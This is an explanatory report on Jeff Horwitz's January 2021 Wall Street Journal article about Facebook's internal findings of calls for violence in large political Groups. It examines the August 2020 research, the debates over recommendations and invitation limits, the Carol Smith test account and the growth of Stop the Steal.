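# Jeff Horwitz's January 2021 report on calls for violence in Facebook Groups

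## Facebook Groups and the article of 31 January 2021

Facebook Groups are forums within Facebook for people who share an interest, such as amateur rocketry or a presidential candidate. On 31 January 2021, less than four weeks after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the United States Capitol, The Wall Street Journal published Jeff Horwitz's *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul*, a long article on what Facebook's own researchers had found in the busiest American political Groups. It describes a warning that the company's data scientists gave its executives in August 2020, the limited steps that followed, and an overhaul of Groups that Facebook stepped up after the riot. A nearly complete copy is in the record of a House of Representatives subcommittee hearing held on 28 March 2023.

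Horwitz is an investigative reporter who now works for Reuters. The Journal hired him from the Associated Press to cover Facebook (Roush, 2019, *WSJ hires AP reporter Horwitz to cover Facebook*), and he stayed until June 2025, when Reuters made him its tech investigations reporter (Roush, 2025, *Reuters hires WSJ's Horwitz*). He and Engen Tham won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting for their work on the willingness of Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, to expose users to scams and AI manipulation (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

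### How a Group works and gains members

Ordinary users create and run Groups, and a Group's administrators decide who can read its posts. Anyone can read a public Group, only members can read a private one, and a secret Group does not appear to outsiders. Most of the political Groups in the research that Horwitz saw were private and some were secret, yet their posts drew millions of views a week. To read those posts, journalists and academics had to be admitted to a Group, and if it was secret, they first had to find out that it existed. Facebook's employees did not face these obstacles, which is a large part of why the internal research mattered.

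Administrators can hold posts for approval and ban members. Facebook's rules against hate speech and incitement apply inside every Group, but the people who run Groups do much of the daily policing, with advice from the company on keeping order. This works when they want the rules enforced, but Horwitz reported that leaders in major political Groups threatened to ban anyone who reported an offending post.

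In 2020 a Group could gain members through recommendations, invitations, and previews of its posts. A Group recommendation is an automated suggestion to join, which Facebook showed in places such as "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021 and disclosed tens of thousands of pages of its documents, explained in the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021) how Facebook chose which Groups to recommend. She said it chose Groups much as it chose posts, treating a Group with a lot of engagement (likes, comments, reshares) as a good one. Because it is easier to provoke people to anger than to other emotions, she said, the recommendations leaned towards Groups with more extreme content. Haugen's background was in ranking systems, and her account of the mechanism is credible, but it does not measure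 how many Americans joined a political Group because of it.

Members could also invite people themselves, and for a long time Facebook did very little to limit them. Haugen said one person with several accounts might invite 2,000 people a day from each. *Broken Code* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with Horwitz about his book of the same name, quotes the book's case of a single user who sent 400,000 invitations in six months, or roughly 2,200 a day, to Groups for QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory. Horwitz explained that the company disliked treating overuse of its product as a problem. On Facebook, someone who writes a hundred comments in an hour has about a hundred times the influence of someone who writes one, and for years managers also resisted capping invitations or friend requests.

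According to Haugen, when someone was invited to a Group, its posts could appear in their News Feed for 30 days even if they never accepted. Reacting to or commenting on one of these previews counted as following the Group, and its posts then kept appearing. An administrator with a long list of names and a provocative headline could therefore reach people who had never decided to join. Haugen believed, but was not sure, that this continued through the election and up to 6 January. Horwitz had reported that Facebook stopped the previews before the election, and Guy Rosen, then the company's vice-president of integrity, confirmed this to him. Horwitz's account is safer to rely on for the campaign itself, though Facebook did loosen some of its restrictions on Groups after the vote.

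New Groups also had an advantage because Facebook needed time to judge whether a Group was safe. Until close to the election, Haugen said, administrators who lost a Group for violent content could start another under the same name with a clean record. She attended a review meeting where the company decided against aggressive action on the problem because it would slightly slow the growth of Groups in their first days, when a rush of members encourages the founder. She knew only second-hand what Facebook did about it afterwards.

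### The redesign of 2019

In April 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, unveiled a redesign of the service around Groups, which he called the new "heart of the app". Facebook moved posts from Groups higher in the News Feed and gave Groups a central place in its recommendation systems and dating features.

Facebook said the change was meant to help people make meaningful connections with others like them. The focus on hobby clubs also gave the company a friendlier image when critics were complaining that foreign actors could manipulate the News Feed. Facebook was also still answering for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of its users. Its 2020 Super Bowl advertisement celebrated rocket builders, bouldering clubs and people who love rocking chairs.

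Haugen also gave the House January 6th Committee a commercial reason. If people saw only posts from family and friends, they would run out of posts sooner, see fewer advertisements and earn Facebook less money. Groups and pages (the public profiles of organisations and celebrities) give people more to look at. Speaking in December 2021, she was describing an ongoing incentive rather than a document from the 2019 decision, so her remark is better evidence of why Groups were valuable to Facebook than of what Zuckerberg had in mind that spring.

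Zuckerberg told the Journal at the time that Facebook had spent six months making sure it made the shift responsibly, and that it had an obligation not to let its algorithms promote Groups full of dubious medical advice or unfounded conspiracy theories. "If people really seek it out on their own, fine," he said. So a Group might be acceptable on the site but unfit for promotion, and Facebook labeled such Groups "non-recommendable". This distinction does not clearly cover invitations, because someone who receives one from a stranger, followed by a month of posts, has neither sought out the Group nor had it suggested by an algorithm.

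### What Horwitz reported

Horwitz drew on internal documents, unnamed people familiar with Facebook's decisions, and an interview with Rosen. The most important document was the August 2020 presentation, an internal study of the 100 most active civic Groups in the United States ("civic" was Facebook's label for Groups devoted to politics and related public issues). The researchers' findings come from their own text, while the account of disputes inside the company relies on documents and anonymous recollections. It lacks Facebook's version because the company declined to discuss how it had handled the findings. Rosen spoke about what would happen next. The Journal also tried to reach five administrators of one of the Groups, most of whom seemed to have ties to for-profit right-wing websites, but got no answer.

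Horwitz first claimed that Facebook executives knew about the problem. In August 2020 the data scientists told them that misinformation and calls to violence filled most of the top 100 civic Groups, and that about 70% of the 100 were non-recommendable. They said Facebook's existing systems for catching such material were not dealing with it, and asked for ways to slow the Groups' growth, at least until staff had time to address violations.

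The second claim was that Facebook had acted only partially and temporarily. Before the November election it banned some of the most prominent offenders and limited the growth of others, mostly without announcing it. Members of the public-policy team balked at acting against prominent conservative Groups, and managers elsewhere in the company asked how the proposed restrictions would affect growth. The integrity staff, who study and limit harm on the platform, began sending Rosen and other senior executives daily analyses of obvious violations that Facebook's methods had missed. When the violence that the company had feared over ballot counting did not occur in the days after the vote, it began to relax its emergency restrictions, known internally as "break-glass" measures, but it restored them after 6 January.

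The strongest evidence for this second claim is a measure Facebook took after the riot, when it required administrators to approve more of the posts in Groups with a history of breaking the rules. Its integrity staff had recommended the same measure in August, but the company had not fully carried it out before the riot.

Horwitz later told Hendrix that in the spring of 2020 Zuckerberg was worried about too much enforcement in Groups, because someone had taken down a Group he belonged to. By the summer and autumn the data had outweighed this concern, and Rosen was among those backing a hurried effort to clean up Groups, so the dispute did not simply set executives against researchers. In Horwitz's view, the realisation came late.

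Rosen's third claim was that Facebook had dropped its plans to resume recommending civic and health Groups, and that it would disable some of the tools behind Groups' fastest growth and make administrators review more of what members posted. Zuckerberg had signaled the change on an earnings call four days before the article, when he said that people did not want politics and fighting to take over their experience of Facebook.

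Nina Jankowicz, a social media researcher at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, made the main outside criticism. She had heard someone from Facebook recommend Groups to the social-media director of a European prime minister as the best way to reach many people on the site. "My eyes bugged out of my head," she told Horwitz. She objected that Facebook promoted Groups by algorithm without increasing its oversight to match. A few clicks on recommendations could take a user from alternative health to opposition to Covid lockdowns and on to a militia, and mass invitations and previews increased the risk. She had made a similar case in Wired in June 2020, two months before the presentation, in an essay titled "Facebook Groups Are Destroying America". The path from health to militia is an illustration, and she didn't say how many people followed it. Her point about oversight is better supported,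 because Facebook's own researchers reached much the same conclusion about their systems in August 2020.

Rosen denied that the changes were an admission that the earlier rules had been too loose. He said Facebook was adapting to new threats, and that anyone who had looked at Groups several years earlier "might not have seen the same set of behaviors". That may well be true of American Groups, but Horwitz also cited a 2016 presentation, prompted partly by extremist content in German political Groups, in which a Facebook researcher blamed the company's recommendation tools for most joins to extremist Groups. Facebook had therefore met a version of the problem before it made Groups central to its product. Rosen also said that fast growth was in itself neither good nor bad. That is fair as a general statement, but it does little to answer the researchers, who wanted to slow the growth of particular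 Groups while staff dealt with their violations.

The article exists in slightly different versions. The Fox Business reprint, *Facebook knew calls for violence plagued 'Groups,' now plans overhaul*, has a passage missing from the House copy about the "Kayleigh McEnany Fan Club", a Group with no connection to the Trump press secretary it was named after. Both versions then describe death threats in the comments of "the Group" and the Journal's attempt to reach its five administrators, but only the reprint identifies the Group.

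### Who supplied the documents

The article came between two better-known pieces of Horwitz's work. In May 2020 he had reported on Facebook's halting efforts against polarisation, citing the 2016 presentation among other evidence, and Facebook had responded that it had fixed the recommendation problems. The Facebook Files, the Journal's series on the company's internal research, began on 13 September 2021. It drew on screenshots of more than 20,000 documents, most of which Haugen shared, according to Harvard Magazine (2024). Horwitz expanded the series into a book, *Broken Code* (2023), which partly inspired the film *The Social Reckoning*, according to Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Meta Had A Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams*.

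The dates suggest that Haugen could also have supplied the Groups documents, though this is an assumption. Horwitz messaged Facebook employees on LinkedIn in the weeks around the 2020 election and got no reply for a month. He first heard from Haugen on the day in December 2020 when Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team, as he told Stelter (2021) in *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for ‘The Facebook Files’*. They met early that month on a hiking trail in Oakland, according to a column in the Deccan Herald. The article appeared about eight weeks later. Haugen also told the House committee's staff that she had a document from August 2020 about the delay in judging new Groups, and that she had talked to a reporter about what Facebook did next.

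The rest of the evidence either points the other way or is inconclusive. In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, a conversation published by Hendrix (2022), Horwitz recalled that Haugen was hard to reach in the first few months and sometimes went silent. The two said they worked most intensively on the documents during her last three weeks at the company, in the spring of 2021. Asked on television when she had thought of taking the documents out, Haugen said she realized "at some point in 2021" that she would have to do it systematically, as quoted by Snopes (2021). Horwitz also had other sources. He already had the 2016 presentation in May 2020, more than six months before he heard from Haugen. In the opening chapter of *Broken Code*, which Horwitz (2023) reprinted in *From the Page*, he recalls sending hundreds of notes to current employees and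 writes that he and other reporters occasionally obtained "stray documents" before documents began arriving in large numbers.

In the January article, Horwitz did not say who gave him the August 2020 presentation, and none of these accounts links Haugen to it. Her current or former colleagues may have passed it on, or she may have done so herself in those first weeks.

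## What Facebook's researchers found in the 100 most active political Groups

Horwitz did not explain how the researchers behind the August 2020 presentation identified the 100 most active civic Groups, but investigators for the House January 6th Committee later obtained documents on what appears to be the same research. They wrote in a draft memo, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), that presenters at a meeting of Facebook's integrity staff that August had ranked the top 100 by "viewport views", the number of times content appeared on people's screens. The memo leaked, and very little of the committee's evidence on social media reached its final report, according to the radio programme Fresh Air. The memo is still a useful second source because its footnotes cite individual Facebook documents.

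Automated systems decided which Groups were civic. By at least one of Facebook's definitions, a Group qualified if its subject was civic, or if more than 10% of the posts people had written or viewed there in the past seven days were civic. It then kept the label permanently. The systems had trouble with Groups less than two or three weeks old, and in some tests they missed as much as 35% of what they should have identified, so the ranking may have left out some large Groups. At about the same time, Rosen wrote that some of the largest civic Groups were "literally a couple of weeks old".

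### What the 70% figure measured

The researchers found that 70% of the Groups were non-recommendable "for issues such as hate, misinfo, bullying and harassment". Under the recommendation guidelines Facebook (2020) published that same month, content could be ineligible for recommendation but still allowed on the site.

A Group could get the label for false stories or bullying alone, so the 70% is not the share of Groups that contained calls for violence. The researchers' warning about the majority of the top Groups also combined misinformation with calls for violence, and Horwitz reported no separate count of Groups with such calls.

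The figure is also a poor guide to ordinary political Groups. Ranking Groups by views picks out those that were best at getting attention, and if Haugen was right that anger is the easiest emotion to provoke, the top Groups were probably worse than the rest. They were certainly bigger. Content from the top ten drew 93 million views over seven days late in the summer, or about 1.3 million views per Group per day. A member who scrolled past 50 posts would account for 50 of those views.

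### The Groups and their administrators

The evidence of violent talk comes from descriptions of particular Groups. The researchers found "enthusiastic calls for violence every day" in one Group with 58,000 members. Another Group collected the day's most inflammatory news for "a vile crowd that immediately and repeatedly calls for violence". The committee's investigators wrote that the three biggest non-recommendable Groups centred on Trump, the right-wing commentator Candace Owens and the White House press secretary Kayleigh McEnany. They wrote that comments in all three had high rates of hate speech and incitement.

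Most of the 100 Groups were on the right, though "Suburban Housewives Against Trump" was near the top. Horwitz did not report whether that Group was non-recommendable. According to the presentation, the conservative and liberal Groups both grew through very active members and Facebook's own recruitment tools.

Some of the people running the Groups were not American. One Group claimed to be run by Trump fans but was actually run by "financially motivated Albanians", who directed a million views a day to fake news stories and other provocative content. The researchers suspected "possible Macedonian ties" behind "Trump Train 2020, Red Wave", which passed a million members within two months of its creation that summer. The private Group disappeared around the weekend of 18 to 20 September along with two others, according to Snopes' *Facebook Groups Removed for Trump Train, Candace Owens, and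 Ivanka Trump* (2020). The three had more than 1.6 million members between them. The Albanian case suggests a business more than a foreign influence campaign, since the researchers thought the motive was money. They were less sure about the Macedonian link, and Horwitz could not reach the Group's administrators, whose personal pages had also disappeared.

Facebook had taken down more hate speech in Trump Train than in any other American Group. It had flagged another Group for misinformation 174 times within three months, or about twice a day. Both counts include only what Facebook caught, so they depend on how well the company was looking. In the Fox Business reprint, Horwitz identified the second Group as the "Kayleigh McEnany Fan Club" and reported comments there wishing that someone would shoot Representative Ilhan Omar. The researchers believed that its administrators were "deliberately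 creating this toxic atmosphere" and that the Group mostly distributed divisive, low-quality articles from a handful of partisan publishers.

Outsiders could see some of this because the Fan Club was public. *A network of pro-Trump public Facebook groups is promoting right-wing clickbait*, by the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters, described it as the newest and busiest of at least five connected Groups that promoted clickbait sites. The Fan Club started in June 2020 and had more than 2,000 posts in September. By late October it had over 404,000 members, according to Snopes' *Facebook Shutters Pro-Trump Group Posing as 'Official Kayleigh McEnany Fan Page'* (2020), which is mainly about the removal of a different Group with a similar name.

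### How Groups stayed ahead of enforcement

Administrators of large Groups were often open about wanting to break the rules. They coached members on how to word offensive material so that automated filters would miss it, and told them to put their most outrageous remarks in comments under other people's posts. The committee's investigators found that Facebook's systems were weak at detecting hate speech and incitement, especially in comments.

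In an email exchange that began on 2 September, an employee gave figures for how little hate speech Facebook's software caught. Facebook removed hate speech automatically only at a setting where 95% of the posts the software flagged broke the rules. At that setting, it caught about 1% of the hate speech on the site. At a setting that caught 10%, more than three-quarters of the flagged posts would have been innocent. Facebook removed a Group after a certain number of recorded violations, or strikes, and the employee believed that three strikes might represent something like 300 actual violations.

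Ryan Beiermeister, who oversaw the work on abusive Groups, told colleagues that most of the worrying ones had very low rates of user reports. Her team guessed that the members were too alike to object. Administrators' threats to ban anyone who complained probably also kept reports low. In October she disclosed that a technical fault had prevented Groups from receiving strikes for violence and incitement for months. Once engineers fixed it, more than 10,000 Groups received strikes and Facebook disabled over 500 of them. The fault may partly explain why the researchers had found the existing systems inadequate in August.

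Administrators regularly set up spare Groups and urged members to join them in case Facebook closed the original. Facebook's staff called these "recidivist groups". When Facebook banned a Group, its organisers therefore lost some time and some members, but not their whole audience.

### The dispute inside Facebook

In an August update, staff warned Rosen, Civic Integrity head Samidh Chakrabarti and Tom Alison, then a vice-president of engineering, that harmful civic Groups "grow faster than our integrity systems can handle". They recommended a team to watch fast-growing Groups in real time and a procedure for handling harmful Groups that software had missed. Rosen agreed the problem was serious, and the company set up a task force. He then wrote to a policy colleague about the proposed measures to slow Groups' growth. He said Alison was "very supportive of slowing them down", but the policy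 staff who worked on Groups were reportedly nervous.

Policy staff reviewed product changes for political and public-relations risk. Andy O'Connell, then head of product policy and strategy, was sceptical. He replied that much of the content was concerning but did not clearly break a written policy. According to the proposal itself, reviewers would need to make "spirit of the policy" calls, judging a Group by a rule's purpose rather than its wording. O'Connell also recalled that Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had been a "hard 'no'" on limiting invitations in an earlier case involving vaccine misinformation. Rosen answered that Sandberg had rejected a limit on users, not on the Groups themselves.

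O'Connell had a point about removing Groups, because a company that closes political forums without a written rule to cite will struggle to show that it treats everyone alike. His argument is weaker against slowing a Group's growth, since Facebook already held that some Groups allowed on the site did not deserve promotion.

The objections from O'Connell that the committee's investigators summarised do not mention party, so only Horwitz's documents and unnamed sources support the claim that policy staff balked at acting against conservative Groups in particular. The investigators did conclude that fear of Republican anger had shaped Facebook's decisions for years. Both accounts say that managers asked how the restrictions would affect growth, and Rosen described the problem as "the usual growth vs. integrity tension".

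On 2 September a data scientist wrote to Rosen about what the writer considered "urgent existential threats" to the company. The data scientist argued that Facebook had "heavily overpromised" on its ability to moderate content and should pause all Group recommendations until after the election. A colleague pointed out that a pause would do nothing about Groups that were already large, and added that staff were proposing such measures partly because they could not find sufficient justification for taking the Groups down.

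Integrity staff responded to this resistance by sending Rosen and other executives daily analyses, and each new list of missed violations made it harder to argue that the existing systems were good enough. Horwitz did not report how executives responded to any particular analysis, and Facebook would not discuss specifics.

### Checks from outside

In October 2021 the NPR reporters Shannon Bond and Bobby Allyn described the presentation, using redacted documents that Haugen's lawyers had given to Congress. Their story, published by Michigan Public as *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*, gives the same 70% figure and the same kinds of violation. It adds details that Horwitz left out, including the spare Groups, and dates the record for hate-speech removals to June through August. Both accounts rest on the same document, so NPR's is good evidence that Horwitz reported it accurately,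 but not that the researchers were right. NPR's account also suggests that Haugen had a copy of the presentation at some point, though not that she gave Horwitz his.

NPR also found an earlier warning, from February 2020, in which staff rated private political Groups a "high" risk for spreading misinformation during the election. Most views of political content in Groups were in private ones, which Facebook's outside fact-checking programme did not cover. This may help to explain why a public Group like the McEnany Fan Club collected so many misinformation flags, since a private Group could have spread as much misinformation and drawn fewer.

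ProPublica and The Washington Post used posts from more than 100,000 public Groups rather than Facebook's own counts. CounterAction, a firm that studies online disinformation, had tracked these Groups between January 2020 and June 2021. It began with Groups where members had posted links to American political websites, then added Groups that shared members with those. The journalists labelled Groups that had since gone offline by hand and used posts from more than 2,500 of them to train a program to recognise political Groups. The program identified over 27,000. When the journalists checked a sample by hand, about 79% were American political Groups, which would put the true number at roughly 21,000.

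These Groups produced 18.7 million posts between Election Day and 6 January. The journalists looked for words that were unusually common in Groups with "Stop the Steal" in their names, and chose about 60 terms that on their own suggested an attack on the election's legitimacy. Another 86 counted only in combination, such as "absentee ballots" with "fraud". About 1.03 million posts matched. The journalists checked posts by hand and found that about 64% attacked the result, while the others included ordinary news reports and posts debunking fraud claims. They therefore estimated that just over 655,000 posts attacked the result, or about 10,000 a day and 3.5% of all posts in the sample.

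The total is almost certainly too low for all of Facebook, because the study left out comments, private Groups and many public ones. But its sample probably leaned further right than Facebook Groups in general, so the 3.5% should not be applied to all political Groups. The typical Group had a little over 1,000 members, which makes the study a better guide to ordinary Groups than a list of the top 100. However, it counted attacks on the election rather than calls for violence. The journalists quoted many posts demanding executions or civil war but didn't estimate how common they were. The August researchers had found much of the worst material in comments and private Groups, which the study excluded, so its results could neither confirm nor contradict their 70%.

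The journalists found that Groups disappeared much more slowly between the election and 6 January than before or after. They used each Group's last visible activity to estimate when it disappeared, and could not always tell whether Facebook or an administrator had removed it. A Meta spokesman denied that the company had relaxed its enforcement and rejected responsibility for the riot, but did not comment on the numbers.

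Not every administrator was coaching people to break the rules. Jerry Smith, who ran one of the Groups in the study, told the journalists that he opposed political violence, but that his Group, United Conservatives for America, had grown past 11,000 members and produced more posts than one person could monitor. Facebook removed it in May 2021. By September he was running another Group under the same name, which was also accumulating violations.

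Two other checks came closer to measuring violent talk. U.S. News & World Report's *Thousands of Facebook Groups Buzzed With Calls for Violence* (2020) drew on a survey of American Groups and described such rhetoric as "not uncommon" before the election. The House committee's investigators identified more than 1,700 Groups with at least one member who later faced charges over the riot. In the QAnon Groups among them, they counted an average of 23 posts a day over the seven months before the riot that mentioned civil war, revolution or 1776, and judged that the vast majority of these posts endorsed or promoted civil conflict. Because the investigators picked only Groups that a defendant belonged to, the count can't be generalized to all political Groups.

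## Whether recommendations or invitations brought people in

None of these counts shows how people came to be in the Groups. Critics who blamed Facebook's recommendations could cite the 2016 internal presentation on extremist Groups, in which Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher and sociologist, wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) had made the figure public in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, eight months before the January article. Lee had also found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political Groups. Most of these were private or secret, and a small set of hyperactive users had an outsized influence in them.

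### What the 64% means

The 64% is the share of joins to extremist Groups that came through recommendations. The share of recommendations that led to extremism could still have been tiny. The figure doesn't cover political Groups in general, but the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), summarising an article by The Markup (2021), put the share of people who reach political Groups through recommendations at about two-thirds, apparently a garbled version of Lee's figure.

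To tell whether the system favoured extremist Groups, we also need to know what share of joins to all Groups came through recommendations. Suppose people join Groups 100,000 times in a month, and 1,000 of those joins are to extremist Groups. By Lee's figure, 640 would come through recommendations and 360 by other routes. The table shows what this would mean if recommendations produced 30%, 64% or 80% of all joins.

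| Recommendations' share of all joins | Extremist joins among those from recommendations | Extremist joins among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 640 of 30,000 (2.1%) | 360 of 70,000 (0.5%) |
| 64% | 640 of 64,000 (1.0%) | 360 of 36,000 (1.0%) |
| 80% | 640 of 80,000 (0.8%) | 360 of 20,000 (1.8%) |

In the top row, joins that came from recommendations are about four times as likely as other joins to involve an extremist Group. In the middle row they are equally likely, and in the bottom row they are less likely. Lee's 64% is true in all three rows. Horwitz and Seetharaman did not report the share for all Groups, so their article doesn't show which row is closest to the truth.

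Lee's own conclusion, that "our recommendation systems grow the problem", does not depend on the system favouring extremists. It holds even in the bottom row, provided that some of the 640 would not have joined otherwise. The number who would not have joined is unknown, because people who accepted a recommendation might have found the same Group by searching or through a friend. The 64% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of joins that Facebook could have prevented by turning recommendations off.

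Facebook did not dispute the number. A spokeswoman told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the company had learned a lot since 2016, but it would not answer questions about how it had dealt with the problem Lee described. Other employees said the problem was not unique to Germany. The day after the article appeared, Rosen (2020) wrote in *Investments to Fight Polarization* that Facebook stopped recommending Groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared stories that fact-checkers had rated false.

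Although the company claimed to have fixed the problem, Rosen gave no figure newer than the 64%, and his remedy could work only on violations that Facebook noticed. Its software missed nearly all hate speech, as employees were telling one another that September. The August 2020 presentation does not settle the matter either, because it counted Groups that Facebook should not recommend without showing how many of them it still recommended.

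### The Carol Smith test

In 2019 a Facebook researcher tested where the site's recommendations would lead an ordinary conservative. The researcher created an account for a fictional 41-year-old, Carol Smith, a "conservative mom" from Wilmington, North Carolina, interested in parenting, Christianity and community life. The account followed Fox News, Donald and Melania Trump, and humour pages that mocked liberals. The researcher then engaged with content that Facebook suggested, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*, and wrote up the results as "Carol's Journey to QAnon".

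On the first day, Facebook recommended memes and broadly conservative Groups, which Carol joined, according to Fox Business' *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*, a reprint of an October 2021 Journal article. The researcher thought the recommended pages had already reached a "quite troubling, polarizing state" that first day. Michigan Public reported that within two days the suggestions included a Group called "Lock Hillary Up!!!!"

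The press accounts disagree slightly about when QAnon appeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021) puts the first QAnon-linked Group on the second day, while Fox Business dates the openly QAnon Groups to the fifth. Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* quotes the study's finding that it took "less than 1 week to get a QAnon recommendation". By the end of that week, Carol's feed was full of conspiracy theories and graphic posts. Groups run from abroad or by people with a record of breaking Facebook's rules on bots had pushed much of this material.

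Carol's account proves that the system could lead someone from Fox News to QAnon in a week, but a single account can't show how often this happened to real people. Carol was also unusually willing to follow suggestions, and as a newcomer she had no long history on the site to influence the recommendations. A second account with the same tastes that ignored every suggestion would have shown how much her own clicks mattered, but none of the press reports describes one.

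Carol did not join the QAnon Group, because the researcher had decided that conspiracy theories did not appeal to her. The recommendations continued anyway, according to an NBC News report summarised by Business Insider. This is the most damaging detail for Facebook, because it means the company was not simply giving her more of what she had asked for. A later study of a liberal test user found a similar distortion, which makes it less likely that Carol's week was a fluke.

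Many of the recommendations were for pages rather than Groups, and they led mainly to conspiracy theories. Only a few of the items reporters described come close to violence, including a video promoting a banned hate group. Facebook called the study an example of its commitment to improving the platform, but an employee who left in 2020 wrote in a farewell note that the company had known "for over a year" how quickly recommendations could lead users to conspiracy theories and Groups.

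### How Stop the Steal grew

Horwitz himself reported the best-known counterexample, a Group called Stop the Steal. Kylie Jane Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, started it on election night in November 2020, and it reached 361,000 members in less than 24 hours. Horwitz reported that Facebook's algorithms had not promoted it. By the election, Facebook had said it was no longer recommending political Groups, although The Markup found that it still sometimes did. Facebook removed Stop the Steal on 5 November.

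When Kremer started the Stop the Steal Group, she and her mother, Amy, already ran Women4Trump, one of the large Groups that spread the slogan, and Trump had been telling his supporters for months that Democrats would steal the election. Amy Kremer later claimed that 1.2 million more people were waiting to join Stop the Steal when it closed.

Copies soon replaced it, and for a time they made up almost all of the fastest-growing Groups on Facebook. In March 2021 an internal task force wrote a report on how they had spread, and BuzzFeed News published the full text that April. Facebook said that the task force had shared the report with the whole company by mistake, and that it was "not a definitive report". It reads like a working paper and wrongly describes the Kremers, who are mother and daughter, as sisters, but its figures came from Facebook's own records of who had invited whom.

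BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports that nearly 43% of these Groups had at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all civic Groups. Size may explain part of the gap, since busier Groups reach five sooner, but it is unlikely to explain a nearly fiftyfold difference.

The task force found that 67% of joins to Stop the Steal Groups came through invitations. About a third were "self joins" by people who had not been invited. Among inviters, 0.3% sent 30% of the invitations, while 82% invited fewer than ten people.

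The largest Group had 137 super-inviters, members with more than 500 invitees each. Of these, 88 were administrators of other Stop the Steal Groups, 73 belonged to Groups that Facebook considered harmful and conspiratorial, and 125 had probably disguised where they lived. Half of the members with more than 100 invitees had messaged or tagged each other, or engaged with each other's posts, in the month before the researchers checked. The task force took this as a sign of coordination, though it thought most of the administrators were real people using their own identities.

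Press reports have made the super-inviters sound even more powerful. In its first story, BuzzFeed News credited the 137 with inviting 67% of the members, but in the full text the 67% includes members invited by anyone. If people accepted the busiest inviters' invitations as often as anyone else's, the top 0.3% would account for about a fifth of all joins (30% of 67%). The real figure may be lower, because 73% of the super-inviters had more than half of their friend requests rejected, which suggests that many people they approached did not want to hear from them.

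At most a third of joins could have come from recommendations, because the rest came from invitations. The actual share was probably much smaller, since that third also includes everyone who searched for a Group or followed a link. Some of these Groups may still have been recommended, because all of them were very new and the software that identified civic Groups worked poorly on very new ones.

But the task force counted joins while Facebook had, at least officially, turned political recommendations off, so invitations were bound to make up a larger share than they would have a few months earlier. Its 67% is strong evidence that a violent movement could grow without recommendations, but it does not show that recommendations had mattered little before. It also can't be compared directly with Lee's 64%, because the two figures did not measure the same thing under the same conditions.

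### Why the invitation limits failed

In 2019 a member could send 2,250 Group invitations a day, close to what the QAnon recruiter in Horwitz's book averaged. Some Facebook employees wanted to lower the limit.

Facebook had seen mass invitations build up Groups opposed to Covid quarantines, and the August 2020 presentation also warned about "mass inviters". Before the election, Facebook cut the number of invitations a person could send to 100 a day. While the Stop the Steal Groups were growing, it added a limit of 30 an hour, but only for inviting friends added less than three days earlier to certain Groups less than a week old. This limit was aimed at people who befriended strangers to recruit them.

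According to the internal report, the second step was a separate limit of 30 invitations an hour for a narrow set of cases. Someone it covered could still send 100 invitations a day, by sending 30 in each of the first three hours and ten in the fourth. Michigan Public reported that Facebook had lowered the limit from 100 to 30, which makes the change sound like a much tighter daily cap.

The task force concluded that the limits had worked "only to a certain extent" and that the Groups had grown substantially anyway. The high cap of 100 invitations a day helps to explain this growth. A determined member could send more than 500 invitations in six days without breaking it, and 137 people using their full allowance could send 13,700 a day. More importantly, the cap could slow the heaviest recruiters but made no difference to the great majority of inviters, many of them ordinary Trump supporters,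 who invited fewer than ten people, or to the third of members who joined without an invitation.

A stricter cap would have caught more of them, but Facebook was reluctant to slow the growth of Groups. According to Vice, another internal report says the company rolled back the 100-a-day limit because it had caused a "significant regression on Group growth". Haugen's lawyers quoted that report in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The date of the rollback is uncertain. Horwitz wrote on 31 January 2021 that daily limits were still in force and might become permanent, while ProPublica dates the report to March. If both are right, Facebook gave up the limit within about two months of his article.

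### Studies using Facebook's own data

Academic researchers have since used Facebook's records from the 2020 election, mostly to study what people saw and how it affected them rather than how they came to join a Group. Tech Policy Press lists papers from this project on feed algorithms, reshared posts, political segregation and the effects of leaving the platform.

The most relevant study is *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón and colleagues, 2024), which traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. It mapped each post's reshares as a branching tree, showing whether the post had spread in one large burst or along a chain of people. Most content spread in bursts, chiefly from pages with many followers. Misinformation spread more through long chains from person to person, and the team estimated that about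 1% of users did most of the resharing, as the Annenberg School for Communication reported.

They thought the difference was probably due to Facebook's enforcement, which concentrated on pages and Groups and left individuals freer to share false stories. This is consistent with a movement that depended on a few very energetic people. But resharing a post is different from inviting someone to a Group, and the study did not measure people joining Groups.

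Newer work has not established whether recommendations or invitations brought people in. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) cites Meta's transparency reports to show that Groups and pages together supplied about 30–35% of what people saw in their feeds in 2021 and 2022. The figure gives a rough idea of how much joining a Group could affect what someone read, but it doesn't separate Groups from pages, and the reports began only after the riot.

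### The dispute over responsibility

The task force wrote in its report that the movements that rejected the election result "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection". Michigan Public presented this phrase, the most quoted in the report, as if Facebook were admitting it about itself. The task force did admit that Facebook's enforcement had been "piecemeal", and that by judging Groups one at a time, staff had missed the harm done by the movement as a whole.

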